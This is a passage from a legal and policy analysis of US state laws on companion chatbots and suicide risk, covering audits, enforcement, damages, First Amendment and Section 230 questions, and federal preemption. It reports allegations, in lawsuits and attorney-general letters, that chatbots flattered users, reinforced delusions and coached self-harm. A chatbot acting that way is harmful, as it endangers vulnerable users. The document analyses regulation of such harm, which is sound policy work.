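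Auditor independence is the hardest problem, because the operator chooses and pays the auditor. The version of Adam's Law that probably won't apply forbids payments that depend on the audit's results, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again in two years would still have an incentive to report what the operator prefers.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

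The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. A pollution reading is easier to recheck than an auditor's opinion of a crisis protocol, which is another reason to include repeatable tests in chatbot audits. Once its registry opens, California could copy much of the design by assigning registered auditors to operators at random, paying the auditors from a fund that operators finance, and having a second auditor repeat a sample of the tests.

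## Enforcement, penalties and the effect on lawsuits

An audit can show that an operator broke the law, but only someone with the right to sue can use that finding to seek a penalty or a court order. New York gives that right only to its attorney general, and Oregon gives it only to people who were harmed. California relied on private suits in SB 243, then combined public and private enforcement in Adam's Law.

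### Who can sue and what they must prove

A private right of action lets harmed individuals, not only public officials, sue under a statute. Some statutes also provide for statutory damages, a fixed sum that plaintiffs can collect without proving how much the harm cost them.

| Law | Who can sue | What they must prove | Money available |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 law | Attorney general | A violation, or that one is about to happen | Up to $15,000 a day |
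| SB 243 | Injured person | A violation that caused an injury in fact | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Injured person | A violation that caused a financial loss or other injury in fact | Same as SB 243 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Person with an economic loss | A violation that caused the loss | Actual damages, which a judge may increase |
| Washington HB 2225 | Attorney general | A violation | Up to $7,500 per violation |
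| Adam's Law | Public prosecutors | A negligent or intentional violation | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child for each violation |
| Adam's Law | Harmed child | A violation of certain duties that caused actual harm | Actual damages |

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1703* lets New York's attorney general act without showing that anyone was hurt, and seek an injunction before a violation happens. The fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to the law firm Manatt. A bereaved family can't sue under this statute, but it can still bring an ordinary negligence claim.

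SB 243 and Oregon's SB 1546 leave enforcement to the people harmed. The Daily Journal notes that SB 243 has no civil penalties, and Miller Nash points out that Oregon's attorney general cannot enforce SB 1546. California prosecutors can probably still act on a breach of SB 243 through the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. SB 243 lets people sue over an "injury in fact", which seems broad enough to include physical injury and probably serious distress. But someone who wasn't given a required hotline number and came to no harm would have a weak case.

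Washington's law offers limited help to a bereaved family that wants to sue. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) makes any breach an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which Gluck calls a "backdoor" private right of action. But a private plaintiff must still prove an injury to "business or property". In April 2026, weeks after the legislature passed HB 2225, Justice Gordon McCloud (2026), writing for the state's Supreme Court in *Montes v. SPARC Group LLC*, confirmed that only economic losses qualify, which excludes personal injury and mental distress. The plaintiff had paid $6 for leggings falsely advertised as reduced from $12.50, and she lost because she got what she paid for.

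A paying subscriber might still have a claim if a company advertised crisis protection that didn't work, because the court accepted that a product worth less than advertised can cause an economic loss. The subscriber might recover only a few months' fees. A judge can triple the damages, with the increased award capped at $25,000 (Mondaq), but the law has no statutory damages (Morgan Lewis, 2026). But even a tiny loss could support a request for an injunction. The attorney general has a far easier task because the office doesn't have to prove injury or causation, and the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 19.86.140* allows a penalty for each violation.

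Adam's Law, as posted on GovBuddy, lets the Attorney General, district attorneys and some city and county lawyers seek penalties. Local offices keep the penalties they win, so they have a reason to bring cases and perhaps to prefer lucrative ones. Only the Attorney General can seek an injunction on the public's behalf.

A harmed child, or a parent acting for the child, can also ask for an injunction. Emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress", and financial harm must exceed $1,000. The child can sue over the crisis protocol, usage reminders, default settings, AI notices and the chatbot's behaviour, but not over a missing risk assessment, an overdue audit or misuse of personal data. Private plaintiffs can't base a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, the statute the Raines are using to seek their safety measures, on a breach of Adam's Law.

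Adam's Law doesn't mention a parent's own loss when a child dies, so families would probably still need California's ordinary wrongful death law. Most duties in Adam's Law apply only to an operator that "allows child users once age has been determined". If a chatbot excluded minors but a 15-year-old passed its age check as an adult, the operator could argue that it never owed her those protections.

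### What 10,000 missed referrals could cost

Suppose a software update in September 2027 disables a chatbot's crisis referrals for 30 days. During that time, 10,000 Californians, 2,000 of them under 18, tell it they are thinking about suicide, and none receives a hotline number. Each person sends 20 such messages over four conversations.

The minimum damages under SB 243, shown in the table, depend on how a court counts violations and on how many users can prove that the missing referral injured them.

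| What counts as one violation | All 10,000 prove injury | 500 prove injury |
|---|---|---|
| Each affected user | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Each conversation | $40 million | $2 million |
| Each message | $200 million | $10 million |

SB 243 doesn't settle which row is right. It forbids an operator to let a chatbot engage with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol". A court could find a new breach in every conversation, one continuing breach, or perhaps none if the operator had a sound protocol that briefly failed. Plaintiffs whose actual damages exceed the minimum receive the larger amount, so a few deaths could cost the operator more than all the other claims combined.

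Adam's Law covers only the 2,000 children. At one violation per child, prosecutors could seek up to $10 million if the operator was negligent or $30 million if it acted intentionally. Counting each conversation separately would raise those limits to $40 million and $120 million. A judge could award much less. Remedies under the two laws are cumulative, so the operator could face both sets of claims for the same 30 days.

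In New York, the same fault would cost at most $450,000 ($15,000 a day for 30 days), whether it affected ten people or 10,000. That is a small sum for a large company, but the company can calculate it in advance.

Oregon's law doesn't define "violation" either. The law firm Baker Botts warns that counting each message as a separate violation could push one user's claim into the tens of thousands of dollars. It compares Oregon's law with Illinois' biometric privacy statute, which produced thousands of lawsuits and billions of dollars in settlements. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court decided that the restaurant chain White Castle could have violated that statute every time an employee scanned a fingerprint. The company estimated that claims for about 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. Illinois legislators changed the statute the next year so that each person could recover damages only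 once.

The comparison with Illinois exaggerates Oregon's risk in one respect, because Oregon plaintiffs must show an injury, while Illinois plaintiffs need not prove any harm beyond the violation itself. Having to prove each person's injury would also make a class action difficult. Still, legislators could avoid the dispute by defining how violations are counted, for example as one per user per day.

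### How a mandate changes an ordinary injury suit

For a family whose child has died, a negligence claim will usually be worth far more than $1,000. The family must prove that the company owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the death. A safety statute can make the failure much easier to prove. California's Evidence Code presumes that a company was careless if the family shows all of the following:

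- the company violated a statute
- the violation caused the death or injury
- the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect.

The company can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. A breach carries less weight in Washington, where a jury may treat it as evidence of negligence but doesn't have to.

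If a 20-year-old Californian died after repeatedly telling a chatbot over a month that she was suicidal, and it never showed her a crisis line, her family could readily show that SB 243 required a referral and that the legislature meant it to protect people like her. They would still have to persuade a jury that seeing the number would probably have saved her. The company could cite the research trials in which few people used the crisis services an app had shown them.

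If the chatbot did display the number, the company will cite the same statute in its own defence. Courts generally accept compliance with a safety law as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof, because such laws usually set a minimum. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that SB 243 doesn't relieve operators of their obligations under other laws. Oregon's law and California's Adam's Law include similar clauses. An operator that had displayed 988 a hundred times could therefore tell a jury that it did what the state required, and the family could reply that a reasonable company with hundreds of flagged messages would have done more.

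Some laws and proposals offer companies legal protection for complying. Under Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots, a supplier that files and follows a suitable safety policy has a defence against certain professional-licensing claims. An early version of California's SB 813, on outside verification of AI systems, would have given certified developers some protection in injury suits.

A liability shield gives companies a strong reason to comply, and it can make outside checks attractive to them. But if the requirements are weak, it can protect companies that have done little to make their chatbots safe. If SB 243 had included a shield, a company might have escaped liability by displaying a hotline number, even if its chatbot then wrote something harmful.

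### Risk assessments and chat logs as evidence

The risk assessments that Adam's Law requires could be very useful to a plaintiff. Suppose an assessment written in March notes that alerts to parents often fail on new accounts. The operator launches the chatbot anyway, and in May a child with a new account dies without an alert reaching anyone. The assessment would show that the operator foresaw the failure. It could also help a prosecutor argue that the violation was intentional, which would triple the maximum penalty.

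The operator must keep the documents an auditor needs, and an unredacted copy of the audit report, while the chatbot is deployed and for five years afterward. A report becomes confidential when the operator submits it to the Attorney General. But nothing in Adam's Law exempts the operator's own copy from discovery, the process in which each side of a lawsuit obtains documents from the other. A judge would probably let a family's lawyers read that copy but order them not to publish it.

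Operators must give outsiders a way to report child safety incidents directly to them, and these complaints can also become evidence of what the operator knew. If a mother reports in June that a chatbot discussed suicide with her son, the operator will struggle to claim in August that it didn't know about the problem.

The operator must keep a child's crisis conversations for three years in a "usable and exportable form". This duty begins when the operator notifies a parent or learns of a death or serious self-harm. Until then, the operator may be free to delete the chats on its normal schedule. A parent can help trigger the duty by telling the company what happened. SB 243 has no similar rule for adults, so a family like Zane Shamblin's would depend on the general duty to preserve evidence once a company expects a lawsuit.

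This strengthens CalChamber's objection that candid risk assessments would help plaintiffs. California keeps the records of hospital peer review committees out of most lawsuits so that doctors will criticise one another frankly. Legislators could protect chatbot assessments in the same way, but families would lose some of their best evidence of what a company knew. A narrower rule could protect the company's opinions while leaving its test results available to plaintiffs.

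### Public enforcement so far

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own states' courts under general consumer protection laws, without waiting for chatbot laws to take effect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a Platformer article, lists seven states with Republican attorneys general (Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) and Arizona, whose attorney general is not a Republican. The states allege that ChatGPT wins users' trust and then reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and coaches people to harm themselves or others.

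The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that it tests ChatGPT adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). A state that proves deception usually doesn't have to prove that the deception caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a family's case. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want both financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. To get the safeguards, the states will need to prove that the product's design was unlawful too, because a judge who finds only that OpenAI's statements were misleading might just order it to correct them.

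OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted rules for the whole industry. Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before ChatGPT for Teens launched in August. That timing could weaken the case for an injunction, which governs future conduct, but it wouldn't excuse past violations. The states answer that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous, and Common Sense Media's October tests partly support them.

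Florida's suit, which began in June, asks for more drastic orders. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the state wants to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing AI models without third-party guardrails.

Attorneys general have also used letters and investigations. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta, Character Technologies and other companies about sycophantic and delusional replies. Besides the reporting protocols and outside research already described, they asked for independent audits, published timelines for responding to harmful replies, and direct notice to users who had received those replies. They gave the companies until 16 January 2026 to commit to the changes. The letter has no legal force, but companies that received it will find it harder to argue later that these harms were unforeseeable.

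Several states began investigating Character.AI after the Garcia lawsuit and found potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The states also warned that a buyer could reverse the company's voluntary limits on minors.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. In October 2026 it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) places the subpoenas amid wider concern about the most advanced models, so they may have little to do with crisis detection. Neither step means the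 Commission has found a violation.

SB 243 can do little for the families in the best-known lawsuits. Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin and Alice Carrier all died before it took effect in January 2026, and courts presume that a new statute doesn't apply to earlier events. The Washington and Oregon laws can't support any claims until 2027.

### Liability alone or prescribed features

Some critics of prescriptive rules would rely on lawsuits instead. A company that expects to pay for the deaths it causes has a reason to find the cheapest safeguards that work, including ones no legislator has thought of. A law that requires an hourly reminder gives the company a reason to display the reminder but not to do more. Companies also know far more about their products than legislators do.

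Liability for harm caused by chatbots has two weaknesses that the economist Steven Shavell identified in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He argued that liability works well when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, but gives companies too little incentive to prevent harm when they couldn't pay for it or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

Character Technologies' bankruptcy leaves injured users competing with other creditors for a limited sum. A small company that can lose only what it owns may risk using weak safeguards, since it keeps the profits if nobody is hurt. Legislators could require operators to carry insurance, as states do for drivers. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect a chatbot before it harmed anyone, although they might refuse to cover the riskiest products.

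Victims also have trouble suing. After a death, the family may never learn what a chatbot wrote, and even a family with the full logs must prove that the replies caused the death. Few lawyers would take the case of a teenager who became lonelier and more dependent on a chatbot over a year but suffered no injury that a court could easily value.

Lawsuits also take a long time to change a product. States sued Meta in 2023 over harm to children on its platforms, and the company agreed to stronger safety measures in August 2026 as part of an $18 billion settlement. Liability on that scale can hurt even a very large company. But children kept using the platforms for almost three years before the agreement, and it didn't bind Meta's competitors. Fortune reports that Meta quickly urged them to adopt similar measures.

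These weaknesses don't justify every prescribed feature, and a poorly chosen time limit is a bad rule even if lawsuits are slow. Shavell concluded that liability and regulation often work best together. The case for regulation is strongest for duties that make lawsuits possible, because a jury can't judge whether a company was careless if the company never tested its crisis detector or has deleted the conversations. Adam's Law requires operators to keep such evidence for some children, but California has no comparable chatbot rule for adults.

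## Constitutional and federal limits on these rules

A company can ask a federal judge to block a state's chatbot law before anyone enforces it. By early December 2026, no company or trade group appears to have done this for SB 243, Adam's Law, or the chatbot laws of New York, Washington and Oregon. The rulings that would guide such a case come from lawsuits over deaths and from challenges to laws on social media, pornography and other uses of AI.

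Companies may be waiting to sue because most of the new duties haven't started, but delay can hurt their case. Minnesota banned "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, from 1 August 2026. xAI, the maker of Grok, sued days before the ban began (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation law banning nudification technology*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused to block the ban mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed, and did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI has appealed. An operator that waited until June 2027 to challenge Adam's Law, which Newsom signed in September 2026, might also be refused because of the delay.

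Most objections rest on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. A judge first decides how closely to examine the law. Strict scrutiny usually applies when a law restricts speech because of its content. The state must then show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary, and it usually loses. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a reasonably close fit between the law and that interest, and state laws often survive it. A law that regulates business conduct and barely affects speech gets much lighter review.

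### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the Garcia case because, it argued, the First Amendment barred all the claims. This was the first motion to dismiss in any of the chatbot suits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. The company relied on its users' right to receive speech. Judge Anne Conway's ruling of 21 May 2025 made three points that matter here:

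- The company could argue on its users' behalf. The Supreme Court had once let a beer seller do the same for young men whom a state had barred from buying beer.
- She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared it to video game characters and social media posts, but hadn't explained why words that a language model strings together are speech.
- Character.AI counted as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it.

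Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected until both sides had gathered evidence, and the parties settled before she returned to the question. Companies have no automatic right to appeal this kind of ruling immediately, as the free speech group FIRE explains on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The best-known decision on the subject therefore leaves the question unresolved, and because it came from a trial judge, it does not bind any other court.

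The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks the judge got this badly wrong, since stringing words together is what speech means. In his view, the only real question is whose speech it is. The think tank AEI relies on Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association, the 2011 Supreme Court decision that gave video games full First Amendment protection. In a brief in the case, EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed to the human choices behind a chatbot's words and to users' right to receive them. EFF warns that if output had no protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it.

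The opposing view is that speech requires a speaker who intends to convey a meaning. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from Megan Garcia's lawyers, presents the model as a defective product. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief arguing that the outputs are not protected speech. Conway also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform's choices are still expressive when it leaves them to an AI. Goldman replies that the opinion isn't law because it was a concurrence.

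EFF's warning is hard to rebut, and a higher court will probably protect at least some chatbot output. That wouldn't end the lawsuits, because courts already hold people liable for some words that contribute to a suicide. In 2014 Minnesota's Supreme Court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it, even where the assistance consists of words. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone to kill himself. Under the Minnesota ruling, a company would face greater legal risk if its chatbot gave a suicidal user practical help than if the chatbot only agreed that life was hopeless.

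Conway's distinction between the app and its expression matters more for safety rules, because it suggests that a court can fault a company for lacking a parental alert without judging anything the chatbot wrote. Goldman calls the distinction "completely nonsensical" because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. That criticism is fair for claims about flattery or romance, where the alleged defect is in the words, but it is much less persuasive for a parental alert, which works the same way whatever the chatbot writes. Congress could settle part of the dispute by passing the AI LEAD Act, a bill by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley that would apply product liability law to AI systems.

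The next ruling may come from the Florida State University shooting case, in which a widow has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). No appeals court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output.

### Whether required warnings are compelled speech

The government generally can't force a company to deliver the government's message. This objection doesn't depend on Garcia, because a crisis notice is a message the state requires, whoever or whatever wrote the rest of the conversation.

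The main exception comes from Zauderer, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer's advertisements. Under that ruling, states may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. In April 2026, California's Senate Judiciary Committee applied the case to the notices in an early version of Adam's Law. It concluded that the notices appeared to be minimal impositions that served the state's compelling interest in protecting children.

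The committee's conclusion is probably right, but it didn't address one difficulty. A chat is not an advertisement, and in 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply Zauderer to a California law that made pregnancy centres post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The notice concerned services the centres didn't provide, and abortion is controversial. Chatbot companies don't provide the 988 line either, but few people dispute that it exists or that a suicidal person might need it. The Court also said it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings.

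Recent social media cases show where a mandatory warning becomes legally riskier. NetChoice sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law that makes platforms display mental health warnings, which *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes as "state-scripted". A judge had already blocked a similar measure in Colorado (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). California (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*) and Minnesota (Law360, *Minn. Social Media Mandate Muzzles Sites, Says Tech Group*) also face suits over their versions. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked health warnings that Texas had ordered for pornography sites.

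Researchers dispute the claims those labels make about how a product affects people's minds, whereas the statement "You are talking to an AI" is true. Besides the AI notice and the crisis referral, SB 243 requires operators to disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That disclosure resembles a warning label, so it is probably the required notice most vulnerable to a legal challenge, even though it does the least for a user in danger.

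### Whether age checks burden adults

In Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton, decided 6–3 in June 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Earlier decisions had applied strict scrutiny to similar rules, but the majority applied intermediate scrutiny. It reasoned that states may keep such material from children, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, and that any burden on adults is incidental. The dissenters would have required the state to show that it couldn't protect children with less effect on adults.

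Paxton made one of Goldman's objections to Garcia out of date. A few weeks before the decision, he had written that the First Amendment "categorically prohibits" compulsory age checks online, "until we hear otherwise". The decision clearly supports age checks for sexual role-play with a chatbot. It gives much less support to checks for a general assistant, because the Court reasoned from material that children have no right to see, whereas they do have a right to read about algebra, grief and depression.

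Lower courts disagree about how far the decision extends. In March 2025, before Paxton, a federal judge in Arkansas struck down a law requiring age checks and parental consent for social media accounts. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Ohio in NetChoice's challenge to a law that restricts minors' use of social media. In *netchoice*, a page of posts by Masnick and Gellis on the technology site Techdirt, Masnick attributes the Ohio ruling to a "moral panic" and says the judges ignored research showing a more complicated picture. He also predicts that age checks will keep spreading beyond pornography. The Ohio decision helps states that want to regulate chatbots, but judges in California don't have to follow it.

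When an operator has no age signal from a phone, Adam's Law uses the standard for determining age in California's 2024 social media law. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld most of the 2024 law in September 2025 but found it too early to rule on the law's age checks. Two months later, Meta, TikTok, Google and YouTube sued over its requirement of parental consent for personalised feeds, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025). The state's lawyers answered that the law is "about protecting speech". If a court eventually rejected the 2024 law's method of determining age, the same method in Adam's Law would be vulnerable too.

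California would defend Adam's Law by pointing to the phone's age signal, which reveals little about the user, and to the option of giving every user the children's settings. A challenger would reply that those settings limit what adults can do. The challenger would probably choose a sympathetic plaintiff, such as a woman who wants to talk about suicidal thoughts anonymously.

### Whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own words

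Section 230 is a 1996 federal law that protects online services from liability for other people's content. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but usually not Facebook. The law bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

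ChatGPT writes sentences that nobody gave it, though a company could argue that its chatbot only rearranges what others supplied, since the model learned from other people's writing and responds to the user's prompt. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that generates content goes beyond what Section 230 protects, and the law's two original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said they never meant it to cover generative AI. These remarks don't bind a court, but they fit the law's text. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the case.

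Mixed cases are harder. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit decided that a flatmate-finding website was responsible for discriminatory questions it had written, but not for what users typed into an open comment box. By the same reasoning, a chatbot might be protected when it quotes a web page word for word. Character.AI might have been protected for the character descriptions its users wrote, but probably not for the replies its model produced.

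The defence is weaker still against the duties in the new statutes, because those duties govern the company's own conduct, such as writing a crisis protocol. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap, the maker of Snapchat, over a filter that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned the company's design and didn't depend on anyone's message.

### Three mandates compared

The requirement to end a conversation because of its content is the most vulnerable to legal challenge of the main safety mandates. It is also the only one of the three below whose survival depends heavily on the question Garcia left open.

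| Mandate | If output is protected speech | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying a crisis line | Probably survives as a factual notice | Same, since the notice is compelled speech either way |
| Ending a conversation because of its content | Probably fails for adults if the trigger is broad | Much easier to defend, though users may object that the rule penalises what they write |
| Submitting to an audit | Probably survives if the auditor checks facts | Same |

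A rule that stops a chatbot's replies whenever a user mentions suicide restricts speech based on its subject, so it would face strict scrutiny. New York's S 5668, for example, would shut down certain companion chatbots for 24 hours whenever they detected possible self-harm, according to FIRE, which opposes the bill.

Preventing suicide is a compelling interest, but the state would have trouble meeting the rest of the strict scrutiny test. In Brown, California lost partly because its studies showed only a correlation between violent video games and aggression. The state's evidence for a pause would be weaker because it is only indirect. A challenger would also point to less restrictive options, such as a helpline or prewritten messages. False alarms would weaken the state's case further, because the rule would also cut off many people who were not in crisis.

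The same problem affects the Raines' demand for automatic termination, because a court order restricting speech is also government action. Their narrower wording, which covers only talk of methods, has a better chance. An order to block replies that explain methods would have a better chance still, because it would target words that help someone die, which Minnesota's court allowed the state to punish. Adam's Law avoids most of this problem by limiting children's time regardless of subject, so its hour limit should get no more than intermediate scrutiny.

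Audits look more like ordinary business regulation. States have long required banks and insurers to let regulators inspect their records, and an auditor who counts how many flagged children were referred to a helpline is checking a fact. The constitutional risk grows when a law makes a company express opinions. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made platforms report how they define and moderate hate speech and similar content. In a separate case that year, it ruled against another California law that made businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material.

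The risk assessments in Adam's Law are therefore more vulnerable to constitutional challenge than its audits. California can argue that the assessments concern harm from the operator's own product, whereas the earlier law made companies judge other people's speech. The audits are limited to policies and controls, which makes them less informative but probably easier to defend in court.

A law can also be struck down for vagueness if it doesn't give a company fair notice of what it forbids. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit found that parts of California's children's design law probably failed this test, though it rejected the argument that the whole law was an unconstitutional restriction on content. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought the advertising rules in Adam's Law would avoid the problem because they are clear prohibitions. The clause on "disproportionate" flattery is not as clear, and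 a judge could block it while leaving the crisis protocol in force.

### What the president's order can do

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute, and a federal agency sometimes can under powers Congress gave it, but an executive order alone cannot.

On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. Its premise is that a "patchwork" of state rules impedes innovation more than a light national standard would, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. Under the order, the Justice Department created a task force in January 2026 to sue states over such laws. The order also directed agencies to withhold funding from states that pass AI regulations, according to Alston & Bird (2026), and directed the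 Commerce Department to list the most onerous state laws by 11 March. The list had still not appeared weeks after that deadline, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

The order's child safety exception is narrower than its reputation suggests. It appears in the part that directs White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress, which is meant to leave lawful state child safety protections alone. The part that creates the task force has no such exception, so the Justice Department could sue over Adam's Law without breaching the order's terms, though that would be a strange choice politically. SB 243's crisis protocol and New York's 2025 law are in a weaker position because they also protect adults, and the exception doesn't cover those protections.

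The Justice Department first acted against a different kind of law. In April 2026 it joined xAI's suit over a Colorado statute on discrimination by algorithms, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports that xAI argues developing an AI model is itself expressive. If courts accepted this, companies could challenge almost any rule about how they train a chatbot, including the provisions on flattery in Adam's Law.

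Without a federal statute, the department might argue that state laws burden trade between states. That argument has been difficult since 2023, when the Supreme Court let California set standards for pork sold there even though nearly all the affected farms were elsewhere. A rule about chatbots offered to Californians looks similar. The threats don't seem to have discouraged legislators much. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. California and New York passed their strictest chatbot laws after that.

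### What Congress could override

Congress has come closer to preempting state AI laws than the president can on his own, but it doesn't appear to have passed a general ban on them by early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. In 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

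That wording would probably leave most chatbot rules in place. A duty to display a helpline, check ages or end a session after an hour applies to a company offering a product, and the company can comply without changing the model. But a company may have to retrain its model to meet a duty to reduce flattery, and could argue that the rule regulates model development.

The children's online safety packages now before Congress could matter more, depending on how they word their override of state rules. If a federal law overrides only state rules that are "inconsistent" with it, states can usually add stricter protections. If it overrides any state rule "relating to" the same subject, it can override stricter ones too. For example, if Congress required a break reminder every three hours, California could keep its one-hour limit under the first wording but would probably lose it under the second.

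Differences between state laws are a better argument for a national standard than the cost of compliance. A company may apply the strictest rule everywhere, and the strictest rule isn't always the safest. New York's limit on using a child's mental health information, for example, lacks California's exception for safety. An operator that built one product for both states might apply New York's version to Californian teenagers too. A single federal rule could prevent that, and it would also protect children in states that have no such law.

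The case for letting states set their own rules is that nobody yet knows which safeguards work. Washington is about to try hourly reminders, California is about to try hard time limits, and a mistake in one state does less damage than a nationwide one. A moratorium that blocked these laws without replacing them would leave children with only general consumer and injury law, the same protection the Raines had. But states can learn from each other only if somebody measures the results, and so far California plans to publish little more than a count of referrals.

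A federal minimum would address most of both arguments. Congress could require every operator to detect crises, offer a helpline and keep records, and let states add to those requirements. It could also make an exception to memory limits for a child's safety. Companies would still face some differences between states, but they already manage such differences in privacy law.
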